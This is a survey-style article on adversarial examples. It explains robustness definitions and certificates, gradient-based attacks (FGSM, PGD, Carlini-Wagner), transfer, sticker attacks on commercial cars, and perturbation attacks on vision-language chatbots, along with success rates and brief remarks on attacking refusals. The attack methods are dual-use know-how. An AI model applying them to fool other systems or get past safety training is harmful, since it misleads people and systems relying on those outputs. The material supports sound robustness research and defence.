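# Adversarial examples, suffix attacks and the case for stable decision rules

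## What does it mean for a model's output to be stable?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong output, although the right output has not changed. In the best-known cases, the input is a photograph. A person still sees a panda after the alteration, but the model labels it as some other animal. The counterpart for language models is the adversarial suffix, a short token sequence, found by computer search, that an attacker appends to an otherwise unchanged text. The US standards agency NIST (2025) dates adversarial examples against spam filters to 2004 and the first effective gradient-based attacks on neural networks to 2013. The subject matters outside security too, because people and software act on model outputs, as when a filter deletes a message or a car brakes. Decision rules, which turn a model's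 output into an action, differ in how much of the model's instability they pass on to that action.

### Scores first, then a choice

An image classifier is a function from pixels to a label. Its input, x, is a list of numbers, one for the brightness of each colour in each pixel, so a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels is a point with 150,528 coordinates. The model computes a score, often a probability, for each class. Then a fixed rule, the argmax, picks the class with the highest score. *Building a stable classifier with the inflated argmax* (Soloff, Barber and Willett, 2024) treats scoring and picking as separate stages.

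The scores usually come from a neural network. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (Petersen and Zech, 2025) describes the network's unit, the neuron, as a small calculation that multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. Layers of neurons pass their outputs to further layers. Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that is large when the model gives the right answer a low score. To reduce the loss, the training program computes a gradient, which lists how fast the loss would rise or fall as each weight changes.

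The same calculation works on pixels. With the weights held fixed, the gradient of the loss with respect to the input gives how fast the loss rises as each pixel value rises. An attacker uses this gradient to change the image to raise the loss, instead of changing the weights to lower it as training does. Backpropagation, which training already uses, computes this gradient efficiently, as Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) point out in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, so an attack needs no special machinery.

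A language model also scores options and then picks one. It takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and gives each token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. A selection step takes the most probable token, or draws one at random according to the probabilities, and adds it to the text. Then the model runs again on the longer text. A page of prose takes hundreds of these choices, and each depends on the ones before, so changing one early token can change all the text after it.

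### Measuring a change

The altered input is x + δ, where δ is the perturbation. Calling δ small requires a measure of size, and research on images mostly uses two. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single coordinate, and the L2 norm is the straight-line length of the whole change. These norms can rank two changes in opposite orders. Brightening every coordinate of the 224-by-224 image by 8/255 of the full range gives an L-infinity norm of about 0.03 and an L2 norm of about 12. Changing one coordinate from zero to full brightness gives 1 for both norms, so this change is about 32 times larger than the first by L-infinity but about 12 times smaller by L2.

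A perturbation budget, ε, is the maximum size of the perturbations considered, measured in a stated norm. A claim that a model's output is stable is undefined unless it specifies both the norm and the budget.

### Stability at a point

*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) calls a classifier robust at an input x, with radius ε, if every input within distance ε of x, measured in the chosen norm, gets the same label as x. "Stable at x" means the same thing here. Stability therefore depends on the input as well as the model, so one classifier can be stable at one photograph and unstable at another.

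A model's output can be stable and still wrong. If a model labels a cat as a bus, a large radius guarantees only that it gives the same wrong label throughout the neighbourhood. Brau and colleagues therefore define robust accuracy as the probability that an input is both correctly classified and stable at the chosen radius ε, which is ordinary accuracy when ε = 0.

Exact robust accuracy is impractical to compute for a large network, because checking every perturbation within a budget is an NP-complete problem for common network types. Researchers compute upper or lower bounds instead. For an upper bound, they run an attack and count the inputs that the model still classifies correctly under the worst perturbation found. The true robust accuracy may be lower, since a better attack might have found something worse. For a lower bound, they compute certificates, which are proofs that no perturbation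 within a given radius changes the output, and count the correctly classified inputs that have one. Most published figures for robust accuracy come from attacks, so they are upper bounds. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, give another common measure, the average or median size of the smallest perturbation that causes a misclassification.

The simplest certificate needs the margin, which is the gap between the two highest scores, and the Lipschitz constant, L, which bounds how much a function's output can change per unit of change in its input.

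Suppose a two-class model gives a photograph a score of 3.1 for "cat" and 1.9 for "dog", a margin of 1.2. Suppose also that the difference between the two scores can change by at most L = 4 for each unit of L2 distance that the input moves. A perturbation has to bring the difference down to zero to flip the label, which takes a length of at least 1.2 ÷ 4 = 0.3, so every shorter perturbation leaves the label at "cat". Petersen and Zech prove the general statement in a few lines. The safe radius would shrink to 0.03 if L were 40, or if L stayed at 4 and the margin fell to 0.12.

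The 4 above bounds how fast the *difference* between the scores can change. Often L applies to the whole list of scores instead, and the margin must then be divided by a larger number, because the cat score can fall while the dog score rises. Under the L-infinity norm, each score can move by up to L per unit, so the gap can close at up to 2L and the safe radius is the margin divided by 2L. Under L2, the list as a whole can move by up to L, so the gap can close at up to √2·L and the radius is the margin divided by √2·L. With the same margin of 1.2 and L = 4, the radii are 0.15 and about 0.21. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022) proves that no larger radius follows from the Lipschitz constant alone. With more than two classes, one can also repeat the two-class check for every rival class, using a separate constant for each difference, as *Lipschitz-Based Robustness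 Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) does.

The certified radius is a lower bound, and it can be much smaller than the change needed to alter the model's output. An easy way to get L for a network is to multiply the constants of its layers. If each of ten layers can at most double a change, this gives L = 1,024, even if no real image makes all ten double it at once. A tiny certified radius may therefore mean that the model is fragile, or only that the estimate of L is too high.

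### Chance, retraining and the chosen label

Stability is a worst-case standard because its definition covers every perturbation within the radius. Random noise is a far weaker test. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) showed that where the boundary between classes curves only gently, random noise must be about √d times as long as the worst-case perturbation to change the label, where d is the number of coordinates. For the 224-by-224 image, √d is about 388. If a well-aimed perturbation of length 0.3 can change a photograph's label, random noise of length 100 would typically leave it unchanged. This is because very few directions lead towards the nearest boundary, and a random direction is almost at right angles to them.

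When Fawzi and colleagues optimized the perturbation's direction within a random subspace containing only 1% of the dimensions, the required length fell to about ten times the worst-case length. Random testing can also miss rare failures. Carlini and colleagues consider a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A million trials would have just under a 0.1% chance of catching a failure in such a system. A system that withstands a capable attacker, however, will probably withstand accidents of the same size. Attacks can therefore be used to measure how badly a system could fail, even if nobody intends to harm it.

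Statisticians often use "stability" differently, to mean that a model's output holds up when its *training data* changes. In this tradition, Soloff and colleagues delete one training example, retrain the model, and compare the old and new outputs on the same input. Their criterion limits the share of such deletions after which the two outputs have nothing in common. In security, NIST draws a matching distinction between poisoning attacks, which tamper with training, and evasion attacks, which alter the input of a finished model. Adversarial examples are evasion attacks and leave the weights unchanged. Stability under one kind of change is weak evidence of stability under the other. Goodfellow and colleagues note that models trained on different subsets of the data often misclassify the same adversarial example, so a weakness at an input can persist through the kind of change the statistical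 definition covers.

Stability also depends on whether the scores or the label must stay the same. If a model's probabilities for two classes change from 0.501 and 0.499 to 0.499 and 0.501, the label flips even though the scores have barely moved. A change from 0.98 and 0.02 to 0.60 and 0.40 is much larger but leaves the label the same. Soloff and colleagues stress the first case, in which an arbitrarily small change in the probabilities can change the label because argmax is discontinuous. In *Evaluating Ensemble Methods for Algorithmic Stability Under Data Perturbations* (2026), the inputs at risk are those near the decision boundary, where the top scores tie. The discontinuity is also why Lipschitz constants apply only to scores. As Brau and colleagues observe, no classifier that ever changes its label can be Lipschitz in the strict sense. When a label is certified as stable, its score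 can still change, which matters to anyone who acts only when a probability exceeds 0.9.

### Small to whom?

The L-infinity budget is a stand-in for the requirement that the altered image look the same to a person, which nobody knows how to define formally. Goodfellow and colleagues justified the budget by pointing out that digital images often store each pixel value in 8 bits, which discards any difference below 1/255 of the range, so a classifier shouldn't react to changes smaller than that. But a common budget in image research is 8/255, which is too large for this argument to apply. A budget that size rests on the judgement that people don't notice the changes or don't care about them, and that judgement depends on the pictures. For MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues allowed changes of 0.25, on the grounds that each pixel is essentially ink or no ink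 and people can easily read the altered digits.

The norm is a poor model of human vision. The standard counterexample, included in *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022), is a slight rotation, which is a large change in norm even though the picture looks almost identical. Some changes that are small in norm also alter what people see. In the behavioural experiments of *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019), no pixel norm fitted human perception, and neither did several more elaborate measures. Human vision is not a perfectly fixed reference either. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) found that subtle adversarial perturbations sway people too.

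Despite these objections, the budget is still useful for a narrower purpose. Carlini and colleagues concede that it matches real threats badly, but argue that a model that fails under such a simple restriction will almost certainly fail under more realistic ones. That seems right, and it makes the budget much better for identifying weak models than for confirming that a model is strong.

Text has no comparable stand-in. Tokens are discrete, so a word can't be changed by 1/255 as a pixel value can. We can count edits, but the same number of edits can have very different effects. In a film review, replacing "film" with "movie" leaves the sentiment alone, while replacing "good" with "bad" changes the right answer, even though both are one-word edits. A useful measure would have to track meaning, and working out meaning is much of the model's task.

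Stability is even harder to define for chatbots. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) observe in *Position* that a small norm matters for changes to images because the correct label depends on the picture, and turning a photograph of a cat into one of a dog is not an attack. A rule that a chatbot should never produce harmful text applies to every input, so there is no original meaning to preserve and no obvious limit to set on changes to the input. Researchers almost always leave the attacker's input unbounded.

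### Access, refusal and counting successes

Attackers also differ in what they know. In NIST's terms, a white-box attacker has full knowledge of the model, so can compute its gradients. A black-box attacker has little or no knowledge of the model, and typically can only send inputs and read the replies, which may include scores or just the final label. A grey-box attacker falls between the two, and may know the model's design but not its weights. Still, NIST reports that recent black-box methods fool classifiers with relatively few queries, typically under a thousand. Carlini and colleagues advise anyone testing a defence to assume that the attacker knows how it works, because a defence that resists a fully informed attacker will also resist an ignorant one, but the reverse does not hold.

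Attacks on language models often target refusals. A model trained only to predict text will continue nearly any text, including a request for something dangerous. Developers therefore add safety training, which rewards helpful and harmless answers and teaches the model to refuse certain requests. The model selects the tokens of a refusal by probability, as it does for any other reply, so the question of stability applies to a refusal as much as to a label on a photograph.

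Researchers usually measure an attack by its success rate, the share of attempts in which the altered input produces the output the attacker wanted. Successes are easy to count for a classifier, but for a chatbot someone has to decide whether each reply is harmful, and Rando and colleagues describe how rough those judgements have been. Early studies searched replies for set phrases. Later ones use another language model to judge the replies, and many of these setups count any reply that is not a refusal as a success, even when its content is harmless.

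## How small a change can make an image classifier wrong?

Changing each pixel value by about one step on the usual 0-to-255 scale is often enough to make an undefended classifier wrong if the attacker knows its weights. That was true of a leading model in 2016, and tests published in 2026 found much the same for CLIP, a newer model that some chatbots use to process images. Attackers who can't see the weights usually need larger changes. Printed stickers on road signs have mostly failed against commercial cars.

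Researchers began fooling spam filters in 2004, years before anyone tried the same on photographs. *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2020) describes how Dalvi and colleagues, followed by Lowd and Meek, got spam past linear filters by editing the messages. Most early targets were security tools such as spam and virus detectors, and nobody yet required the change to be as small as possible. A spam message still has to sell something, but it can look odd. Serban and colleagues repeat a complaint by Biggio and Roli, two researchers from this older field, that papers on deep networks often overlook the earlier work.

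### The shortest route to "ostrich"

The demand for a minimal change came with Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took an image x that a network f classified correctly, picked a wrong label l, and looked for the shortest perturbation that would produce it:

minimise ‖δ‖₂ subject to f(x + δ) = l, with every coordinate of x + δ between 0 and 1.

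The range condition keeps the result a valid picture. The label condition is the hard part, because a label stays the same until it suddenly flips, and so gives a search program no hint about which way to go. Szegedy and colleagues replaced it with a penalty, the network's loss for the label l, which falls smoothly as the score of l rises:

minimise c·‖δ‖ + loss(x + δ, l), with the same range condition.

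The constant c sets how heavily the search penalizes the length of the change. If c is too high, the search barely changes the picture and the classifier never labels it l. If c is too low, the change is longer than it needs to be. The researchers therefore solved the problem for many values of c and looked for the shortest change that worked. Because a neural network's loss has many local minima, this procedure can miss the shortest possible change, so the distances they reported are upper bounds on the distance to the nearest mistake.

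"Intriguing properties of neural networks" reports finding small changes that caused errors for every network and every image tested. One of the networks was AlexNet, an influential classifier that sorts ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. Over 64 images, the average distortion was 0.0065, measured as the root-mean-square change per pixel value on a scale from 0 to 1. That is about 1.7 steps on a scale from 0 to 255. The paper's illustration shows randomly chosen photographs, all of which AlexNet labels as ostriches after the changes.

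The experiments on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, compare such fitted changes with noise. A fitted distortion of about 0.06 reduced a small network's accuracy to 0%. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, about sixteen times larger, left accuracy at 51%, even though people could hardly read the digits. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, still larger than the fitted changes, caused no errors on the training images of two networks with hidden layers. The √d rule from the previous section gives a ratio of 28 for these 784-pixel images, so the contrast is about as large as expected.

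Szegedy and colleagues also computed a Lipschitz bound for each of AlexNet's eight main layers. The bounds range from 2.75 to 11, and their product is about 790,000. With that constant, even a margin of 10 between the top two scores would guarantee the label only within an L2 radius of less than 0.00001. The attacks they found had an L2 length of roughly 2.5. The smallest change that causes a mistake is between those two lengths, which differ by a factor of more than 200,000.

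### The same change, another network

Szegedy and colleagues first found that networks trained on different data often share adversarial examples. They split MNIST's training images in half, fitted perturbations to a network trained on the first half, and tested two other networks on the altered test digits.

| Altered digits | Different design, same half | Same design, other half |
|---|---|---|
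| Fitted change, size about 0.06 | 26.2% errors | 5.9% errors |
| Gaussian noise, size 0.06 | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| Fitted change stretched to 0.1 | 98% | 43% |
| Gaussian noise, size 0.1 | 2.8% | 2.7% |

The networks already got about 2% of unaltered test digits wrong. Minimal perturbations raised the error rate above this in a network trained on other data, but an attacker relying on them would still fail on more than nine digits in ten. Enlarging the same perturbations by about two thirds made them a serious attack. A minimal perturbation only just crosses the first network's decision boundary, and the second network's boundary lies in a slightly different place, so the attacker needs a larger perturbation to cross both. The same trade-off between size and transfer appears in the attacks on commercial chatbots.

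### One step along the gradient

The search of 2013 was slow, because it solved a full optimization problem several times per image. Goodfellow and colleagues replaced it with a single step, the fast gradient sign method:

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y)).

Here J is the loss, θ is the network's weights and y is the correct label. The attacker uses backpropagation to compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values, keeps only the sign of each entry, multiplies the signs by ε, and adds the result to the image.

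Suppose three pixel values have gradients of 0.8, −0.002 and 0.3, and ε is 0.007. The changes are +0.007, −0.007 and +0.007. The second pixel barely affects the loss, but it changes as much as the others because an L-infinity limit applies to each pixel separately, so changing one pixel less wouldn't allow another to change more. If the loss were exactly linear within this limit, no other perturbation of that size could raise it more. For logistic regression, the simplest kind of two-class model, this step is the worst case. A logistic regression model that told 3s from 7s with 1.6% error had 99% error on images perturbed this way at ε = 0.25.

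The step damaged nonlinear networks nearly as badly as linear models. On MNIST at ε = 0.25, a shallow softmax classifier (a linear model with one score per digit) got 99.9% of the altered images wrong, with an average confidence of 79.3%. A maxout network, a deeper model, got 89.4% wrong with an average confidence of 97.6%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, a convolutional maxout network got 87.15% wrong at ε = 0.1 and gave the incorrect labels an average probability of 96.6%. The ε for CIFAR-10 applies to rescaled pixel values, so 0.1 is not a tenth of the brightness range.

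Many of these mistakes would have passed a confidence filter that accepted only outputs with probabilities above 0.9.

None of these budgets is tiny, and changing every pixel by a quarter of the full range turns a clean digit visibly grey. The panda photograph in the same paper is a better example of an invisible change. Its ε was 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest bit of an 8-bit image after GoogLeNet, the network under attack, converts the pixel values to its own scale. Goodfellow and colleagues took the success of such a crude method as evidence that networks behave almost linearly.

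### What many small steps add

The gradient is accurate only near the image where the attacker computes it. Kurakin and colleagues therefore took many small steps instead of one large one, recomputing the gradient each time and clipping the total change to keep it within ε. Researchers now usually call this kind of attack projected gradient descent, because the clipping projects the image back into the allowed region. Many versions start from a random point in that region, so that an unlucky start doesn't end the search.

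Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, went back to the minimal-distortion problem and asked which penalty makes it easiest to solve. For the L2 norm they settled on

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · max(Z_other − Z_t, 0).

Z_t is the raw score of the target label, before the network converts scores to probabilities, and Z_other is the highest raw score among the remaining labels. If the target "dog" scores 2 and the highest other label, "cat", scores 7, the penalty is 5c. The penalty falls steadily as the gap narrows and reaches zero when the scores are equal, after which the search only shortens δ.

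Using raw scores instead of probabilities made a large difference. Near the original image, the target's probability stays close to zero in every direction, so its slope gives almost no information about which way to move. For one probability-based penalty, the average slope was about a millionth at the original image and a half at the nearest adversarial example, so no single value of c suits both places. Of the seven penalties that Carlini and Wagner compared, the worst gave changes about three times as long as those from the best.

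They then ran old and new attacks on Inception v3, a strong ImageNet classifier of the time, using 1,000 images that it classified correctly. The table gives success rates, with the average L-infinity size of the successful changes in brackets.

| Attack | Any wrong label | Randomly chosen label | Least likely label |
|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient-sign step | 100% (0.004) | 2% (0.064) | 0% |
| Repeated gradient-sign steps | 100% (0.004) | 99% (0.01) | 98% (0.03) |
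| Carlini and Wagner | 100% (0.004) | 100% (0.006) | 100% (0.01) |

An attacker who only wanted the model to be wrong could typically succeed by changing pixel values by one brightness step out of 255, or 0.0039 on a scale from 0 to 1. A crude attack without iteration worked as well as any other for this purpose, but iteration helped when the attacker wanted a particular wrong answer. In the extreme case, Carlini and Wagner could get any label they chose by changing only the lowest bit of each pixel value.

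The required change is also small when measured by the number of pixels altered, with no limit on how much each pixel can change. On average, changing 48 of the image's 89,401 pixels was enough to produce any wrong label, and changing 410 was enough to produce a randomly chosen one. No attack took more than a few minutes per image.

The middle column also shows that a weak attack can make a fragile model look robust. Someone who had tested Inception v3 using only the single step with random targets would have seen the attack fail 98 times in 100, and might have concluded that the model was hard to fool.

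### One perturbation for every picture

All the attacks described so far compute a new perturbation for each image. *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) recounts that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found single patterns that cause misclassification with high probability when added to any input image. The attacker fits such a universal perturbation to a sample of images, keeping it within the budget, and then adds it unchanged to images outside the sample.

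A universal change, which fools the classifier on most images, is harder to find than an ordinary adversarial example. The smallest change tailored to an image is never larger than a universal change that works on it, and is usually smaller. But an attacker can compute a universal change in advance, without knowing what the camera will capture. The existence of small universal changes also shows that the directions to the nearest decision boundary are related across images. If they were unrelated, no small change could cross most of the boundaries at once.

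The same pattern can work across images and also transfer across models. *Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes an attack designed to do both. The attack uses an open model and dataset to learn one image perturbation and a fixed word substitution for the accompanying text, then applies them to models, datasets and tasks that the attacker cannot access.

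### Stickers on road signs

A digital attack delivers exact pixel values to the model. Photographing an image changes those values through the angle, distance, light and lens, usually by much more than one brightness step. Adversarial examples can still work after someone photographs the altered image, a finding for which Carlini and Wagner cite Kurakin and colleagues. Later attacks on road signs used clearly visible printed stickers or posters that a passer-by might take for graffiti.

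Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested three such sticker attacks on four commercial cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. The attacks aim to hide a sign so that the car doesn't display it to the driver. Because the carmakers' models are secret, they designed the stickers on two open sign detectors and relied on the attacks transferring to the cars. They put the stickers on a stop sign and a 25 mph sign, and drove past at 5 mph on the roof of a car park, three times for each combination.

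Of the 30 combinations, 28 never worked. The other two worked on all three runs, both against the same car's stop-sign detection. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% for transfer between models in the original papers. The attack with the best published transfer rate, 89.8%, failed on every car, while one of the two successes came from the attack with the worst, 18.9%. Laboratory transfer rates were a poor guide to which car would be fooled, and the car that was fooled was more fragile than the academic models.

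Part of the difference may come from the cars remembering signs they have detected. Wang and colleagues showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there. A car with such a memory needs only one correct reading on the approach. If it gets ten independent readings and an attack spoils each with probability 0.9, the attack spoils all ten, and so hides the sign, only 35% of the time.

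The same memory helps an attacker who wants a false sign to *appear*, because one wrong reading is then enough. An attack that succeeds on only 10% of readings has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten readings. Wang and colleagues recalculated published results with the memory included, and the success rates of some hiding attacks fell from a reported 50% to 90% to 6.6% or less, even when the attacker had full knowledge of the model.

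Memory of stop signs can't be the whole explanation, though. The one car without it withstood all six attacks that Wang and colleagues tried, and the car that failed twice had it. The test also covered only slow driving on sunny afternoons, with attacks that nobody had tuned to these cars. It is good evidence that existing stickers don't work on cars in general, but much weaker evidence that a determined attacker with one car to practise on would fail.

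### Models that read pictures and text

Since about 2021, much of computer vision has moved to vision-language models, which handle pictures and text together. One such model, CLIP, converts an image and a set of captions, such as "a photo of a cat", into lists of numbers and picks the caption whose list is most similar to the image's. It learned from web-scale data and can sort photographs into classes it wasn't specifically trained to recognize. One might hope that such broad training also made it stable.

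Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *What Makes VLMs Robust?* that an undefended CLIP averaged 69.8% accuracy on clean images from 16 collections. Projected gradient descent with a perturbation budget of 1/255 cut this to 1.6%, and a budget of 2/255 cut it to zero. A gradient-free attack was less effective but still cut accuracy to 17.6% at 4/255.

Chatbots that answer questions about pictures have the same weakness. Nie and colleagues attacked two open models, LLaVA and Qwen3-VL, on 300 photographs with a budget of 16/255. They tried to change how the model identified an object. The share of correct captions fell from 100% to 21.3% for LLaVA and 28.7% for Qwen3-VL. Accuracy on direct questions about the pictures fell from 100% to 22.6% for LLaVA and 37.9% for Qwen3-VL.

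The weights of commercial chatbots are secret, so attackers compute the perturbation on open models and hope that it transfers. For some years this mostly failed when the attacker wanted a specific wrong description. Then *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (2025) reported success rates above 90% on OpenAI's GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1 with an attack that concentrates the change on the regions containing a picture's main content.

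Attacks appear less damaging when they are built on older surrogate models and measured by plain classification. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* (2025) tested five commercial models, which classified 79.2% of clean images correctly on average. The strongest earlier attack lowered that to 56.8%, and the paper's own method lowered it further. The models already misclassified more than a fifth of the clean images, so the attacks did not cause all of the errors measured under them.

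Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) give the most detailed recent figures in *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* They attacked GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, all of which had successors by December 2026. For each of 100 image pairs, they tried to make the chatbot describe the first picture as if it were the second. They covered parts of the image with grey patches, asked a chatbot questions about the result, and noted which regions changed the answers most when covered. They then concentrated the perturbation in those regions, computing it entirely on open models.

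| Budget (L-infinity) | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 26% | 11% | 1% |
| 8/255 | 82% | 46% | 5% or less |
| 16/255 | 97% | 85% | 70% |

So the budget matters far more here than it did for CLIP under direct attack. At 4/255, where CLIP had no accuracy left, these attacks nearly always failed on two of the three chatbots. The comparison isn't a fair test of the models, because the attacker had CLIP's weights and wanted only an error, whereas the chatbots' weights were secret and the attacker wanted a particular description.

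The definition of success matters about as much. An attack counted as a success if an automatic judge scored the similarity between the chatbot's descriptions of the altered and target pictures at 0.3 or more out of 1. At a threshold of 0.5, the success rates at 16/255 fall to 69%, 59% and 31%, and at 0.7 to 45%, 40% and 11%. The lenient threshold has some support from human raters, who judged 300 outputs from a version of the attack and counted 77.7% as successes, close to the automatic judge's 79.3%. But "success" mostly means the description has moved to roughly the right subject. GPT-5's description contained at least one of three keywords for the target picture 91% of the time, but all three only 22% of the time.

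Claude's column also calls for some caution, because the results depend on the attack used. The 2025 method that had done so well on OpenAI's models succeeded on only 9% of pairs against Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 16/255. A better-aimed attack with the same budget reached 70%, and a version that never queried Claude while building the images reached 64%. Letting the model reason at length before answering made little difference, as 60% of those same attacks still succeeded. The low figures at 4/255 and 8/255 may depend just as much on which attacks people have tried.

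Small perturbations aren't always an attacker's best option, even when the rules reward keeping images close to the originals. *Technical Report on the CVPR 2026@AdvML Workshop Challenge* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest in which 54 teams attacked models that answer questions about driving scenes. Each scene had six camera views, and the second round added a model that the teams could not inspect. The winning team used local blur and visible characters scattered across the images, and another of the top five wrote short phrases into the camera views. The winner's score of 76.63 multiplies the wrongness of the answers by the similarity of the images to the originals. It also counts answers that the model would have got wrong without the attack, so it should not be read as a success rate.

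### What people notice, and what sways them

A budget of 16/255 allows changes of up to about 6% of the brightness range, which a careful viewer can sometimes see. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) reports a study in which participants judged 30% of the images from one attack and 32% from another to be perturbed. Those percentages overstate detection if participants would also have suspected some unaltered images. The paper also describes a case in which OpenAI's o3 zoomed in on an altered region, called it "glitchy", and still gave an answer close to the attacker's target.

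In the experiments mentioned in the previous section, Veerabadran and colleagues found that the perturbations influence even people who don't notice them. At least some of what changes a network's scores therefore also changes human judgements, which counts against the idea that adversarial perturbations are pure noise to the human eye and meaningful only to a machine.

The evidence doesn't show that people and classifiers are equally fragile. An alteration can shift people's choices on average while almost every viewer still names the right object, whereas AlexNet called every one of its altered photographs an ostrich. Viewing time also matters, because someone who sees a picture for a fraction of a second can't check a first impression. An effect found that way is weak evidence about people who study a photograph at leisure.

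## Why do such small changes have such large effects?

A classifier adds up its responses to thousands of pixel values, so an attacker who changes every pixel slightly in the harmful direction can change the total a lot. Researchers understand less well why trained networks are so sensitive in certain directions, and why separately trained networks share those directions. They have attributed this to the geometry of high-dimensional spaces, faint patterns in the training data that help predict the label, and the way networks pack many concepts into few dimensions. Each of these can produce adversarial examples in an experiment or proof designed to isolate it, but nobody has measured how much each contributes in an ordinary network.

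### Adding up small pushes

A linear model multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds the results. If w is the list of weights, the score for an input x is w·x, and a perturbation δ changes the score by w·δ. Within an L-infinity budget of ε, the score rises most if the attacker takes the gradient-sign step, which here moves each pixel value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign. Every term in the sum is then positive:

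w·δ = ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = εmn.

Here n is the number of pixel values and m is the average size of a weight. Goodfellow and colleagues based their explanation on this formula. The budget stays the same as n grows, but the effect on the score grows in proportion to n.

An MNIST digit has 784 pixels. Suppose a logistic regression model gives each pixel a weight of either 0.05 or −0.05, and ε is 0.1. Each pixel can then move the score by 0.005, and all 784 together can move it by 3.92, enough to cut the probability of the right answer from 88% to 12%. If the attacker instead chooses the direction of each pixel's change at random, most of the effects cancel. The typical total is 0.005 × √784 = 0.14, which would lower the 88% only to about 86%. Choosing every direction to lower the score is therefore √784 = 28 times as effective, which is the familiar √n ratio between worst-case and random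 noise.

The logistic regression model whose error on 3s and 7s rose from 1.6% to 99% is a real example of this calculation. Its worst-case perturbation is the signs of its weights, so the same pattern works on every 3 and its reverse works on every 7. Goodfellow and colleagues note that people can't readily see how the pattern relates to either digit.

But a large n isn't enough by itself. The linear argument also needs an assumption about the data or the training, because the differences between classes add up over n pixels too. If 3s and 7s differed by 0.5 at every pixel, always in the direction of the weight, their scores would be 0.5 × 0.05 × 784 = 19.6 apart. With the boundary halfway between them, each score would be 9.8 from it, so a shift of 3.92 would change no labels. The attack works when the useful differences between classes are small or confined to a few pixels while the weights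 are spread over many.

The linear explanation must also hold for deep networks, which aren't linear. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that these networks are nearly linear over short distances, because designers choose components that behave linearly to make training easier. When they moved a digit along the gradient-sign direction, a maxout network's scores changed in nearly straight lines, and the wrong labels persisted over a wide range. They also tested a radial basis function (RBF) network, which responds strongly only to inputs near a stored point. It misclassified 55.4% of the perturbed digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was only 1.2%.

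Linearity still can't be the whole explanation for deep networks. Unlike a linear model, a deep network can represent a function that stays flat around each training image and changes in between, as Goodfellow and colleagues themselves point out. Something about the data or the training must explain why ordinary networks don't learn such a function.

### Why random tests find nothing

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, prove that random testing almost never finds such weaknesses when n is large. They place an input at distance r from a flat decision boundary and draw random perturbations from a ball of radius R around it. The chance that a draw crosses the boundary shrinks exponentially with n. A standard upper bound on that chance is ½(1 − r²/R²)^(n/2). For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 coordinates, the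 bound is less than one in 10¹⁹⁰ when R is twice r.

Their experiments show a similar but less extreme gap. For each image whose label an attack could change, they tried 2,000 random perturbations up to 2, 5 or 10 times as long as the adversarial one, and counted the image if any of these changed its label.

| Test images | Fooled by the attack | Of those, flipped by noise up to 2× | Up to 5× | Up to 10× |
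|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, pairs of classes | 90.0% | 0.2% | 2.6% | 40.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST, pairs of classes | 53.0% | 0.1% | 13.4% | 57.4% |
| German traffic signs, pairs of classes | 77.0% | 0.4% | 5.1% | 36.1% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 94.2% | not tested | not tested | 2.5% |

A test of these two-class networks using noise twice as long as the harmful change would have missed nearly every vulnerable image. But the flat-boundary model is too simple. For CIFAR-10, with noise ten times as long as the harmful change, it gives at most a 1 in 5,000 chance that any of the 2,000 draws flips a given image, yet 40.6% of the images flipped. Either the real boundaries bend at that distance or the attack missed shorter harmful changes.

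Adding random noise during training has the same weakness as random testing. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network on digits with every pixel randomly moved up or down by ε. Its error on gradient-sign examples was still 86.2%, compared with 89.4% without the noise. When the noise was drawn uniformly between −ε and ε, the error was 90.4%.

Sutton and colleagues also describe a case where random testing works. If typical inputs lie closer to the boundary as n grows, random noise keeps causing errors at a steady rate, but such a classifier would be useless. Random testing misses the weakness in classifiers that keep a modest margin, and those are the ones that look accurate and stable in ordinary tests. None of this explains why the boundary is so close to natural images.

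### Does high dimension make it inevitable?

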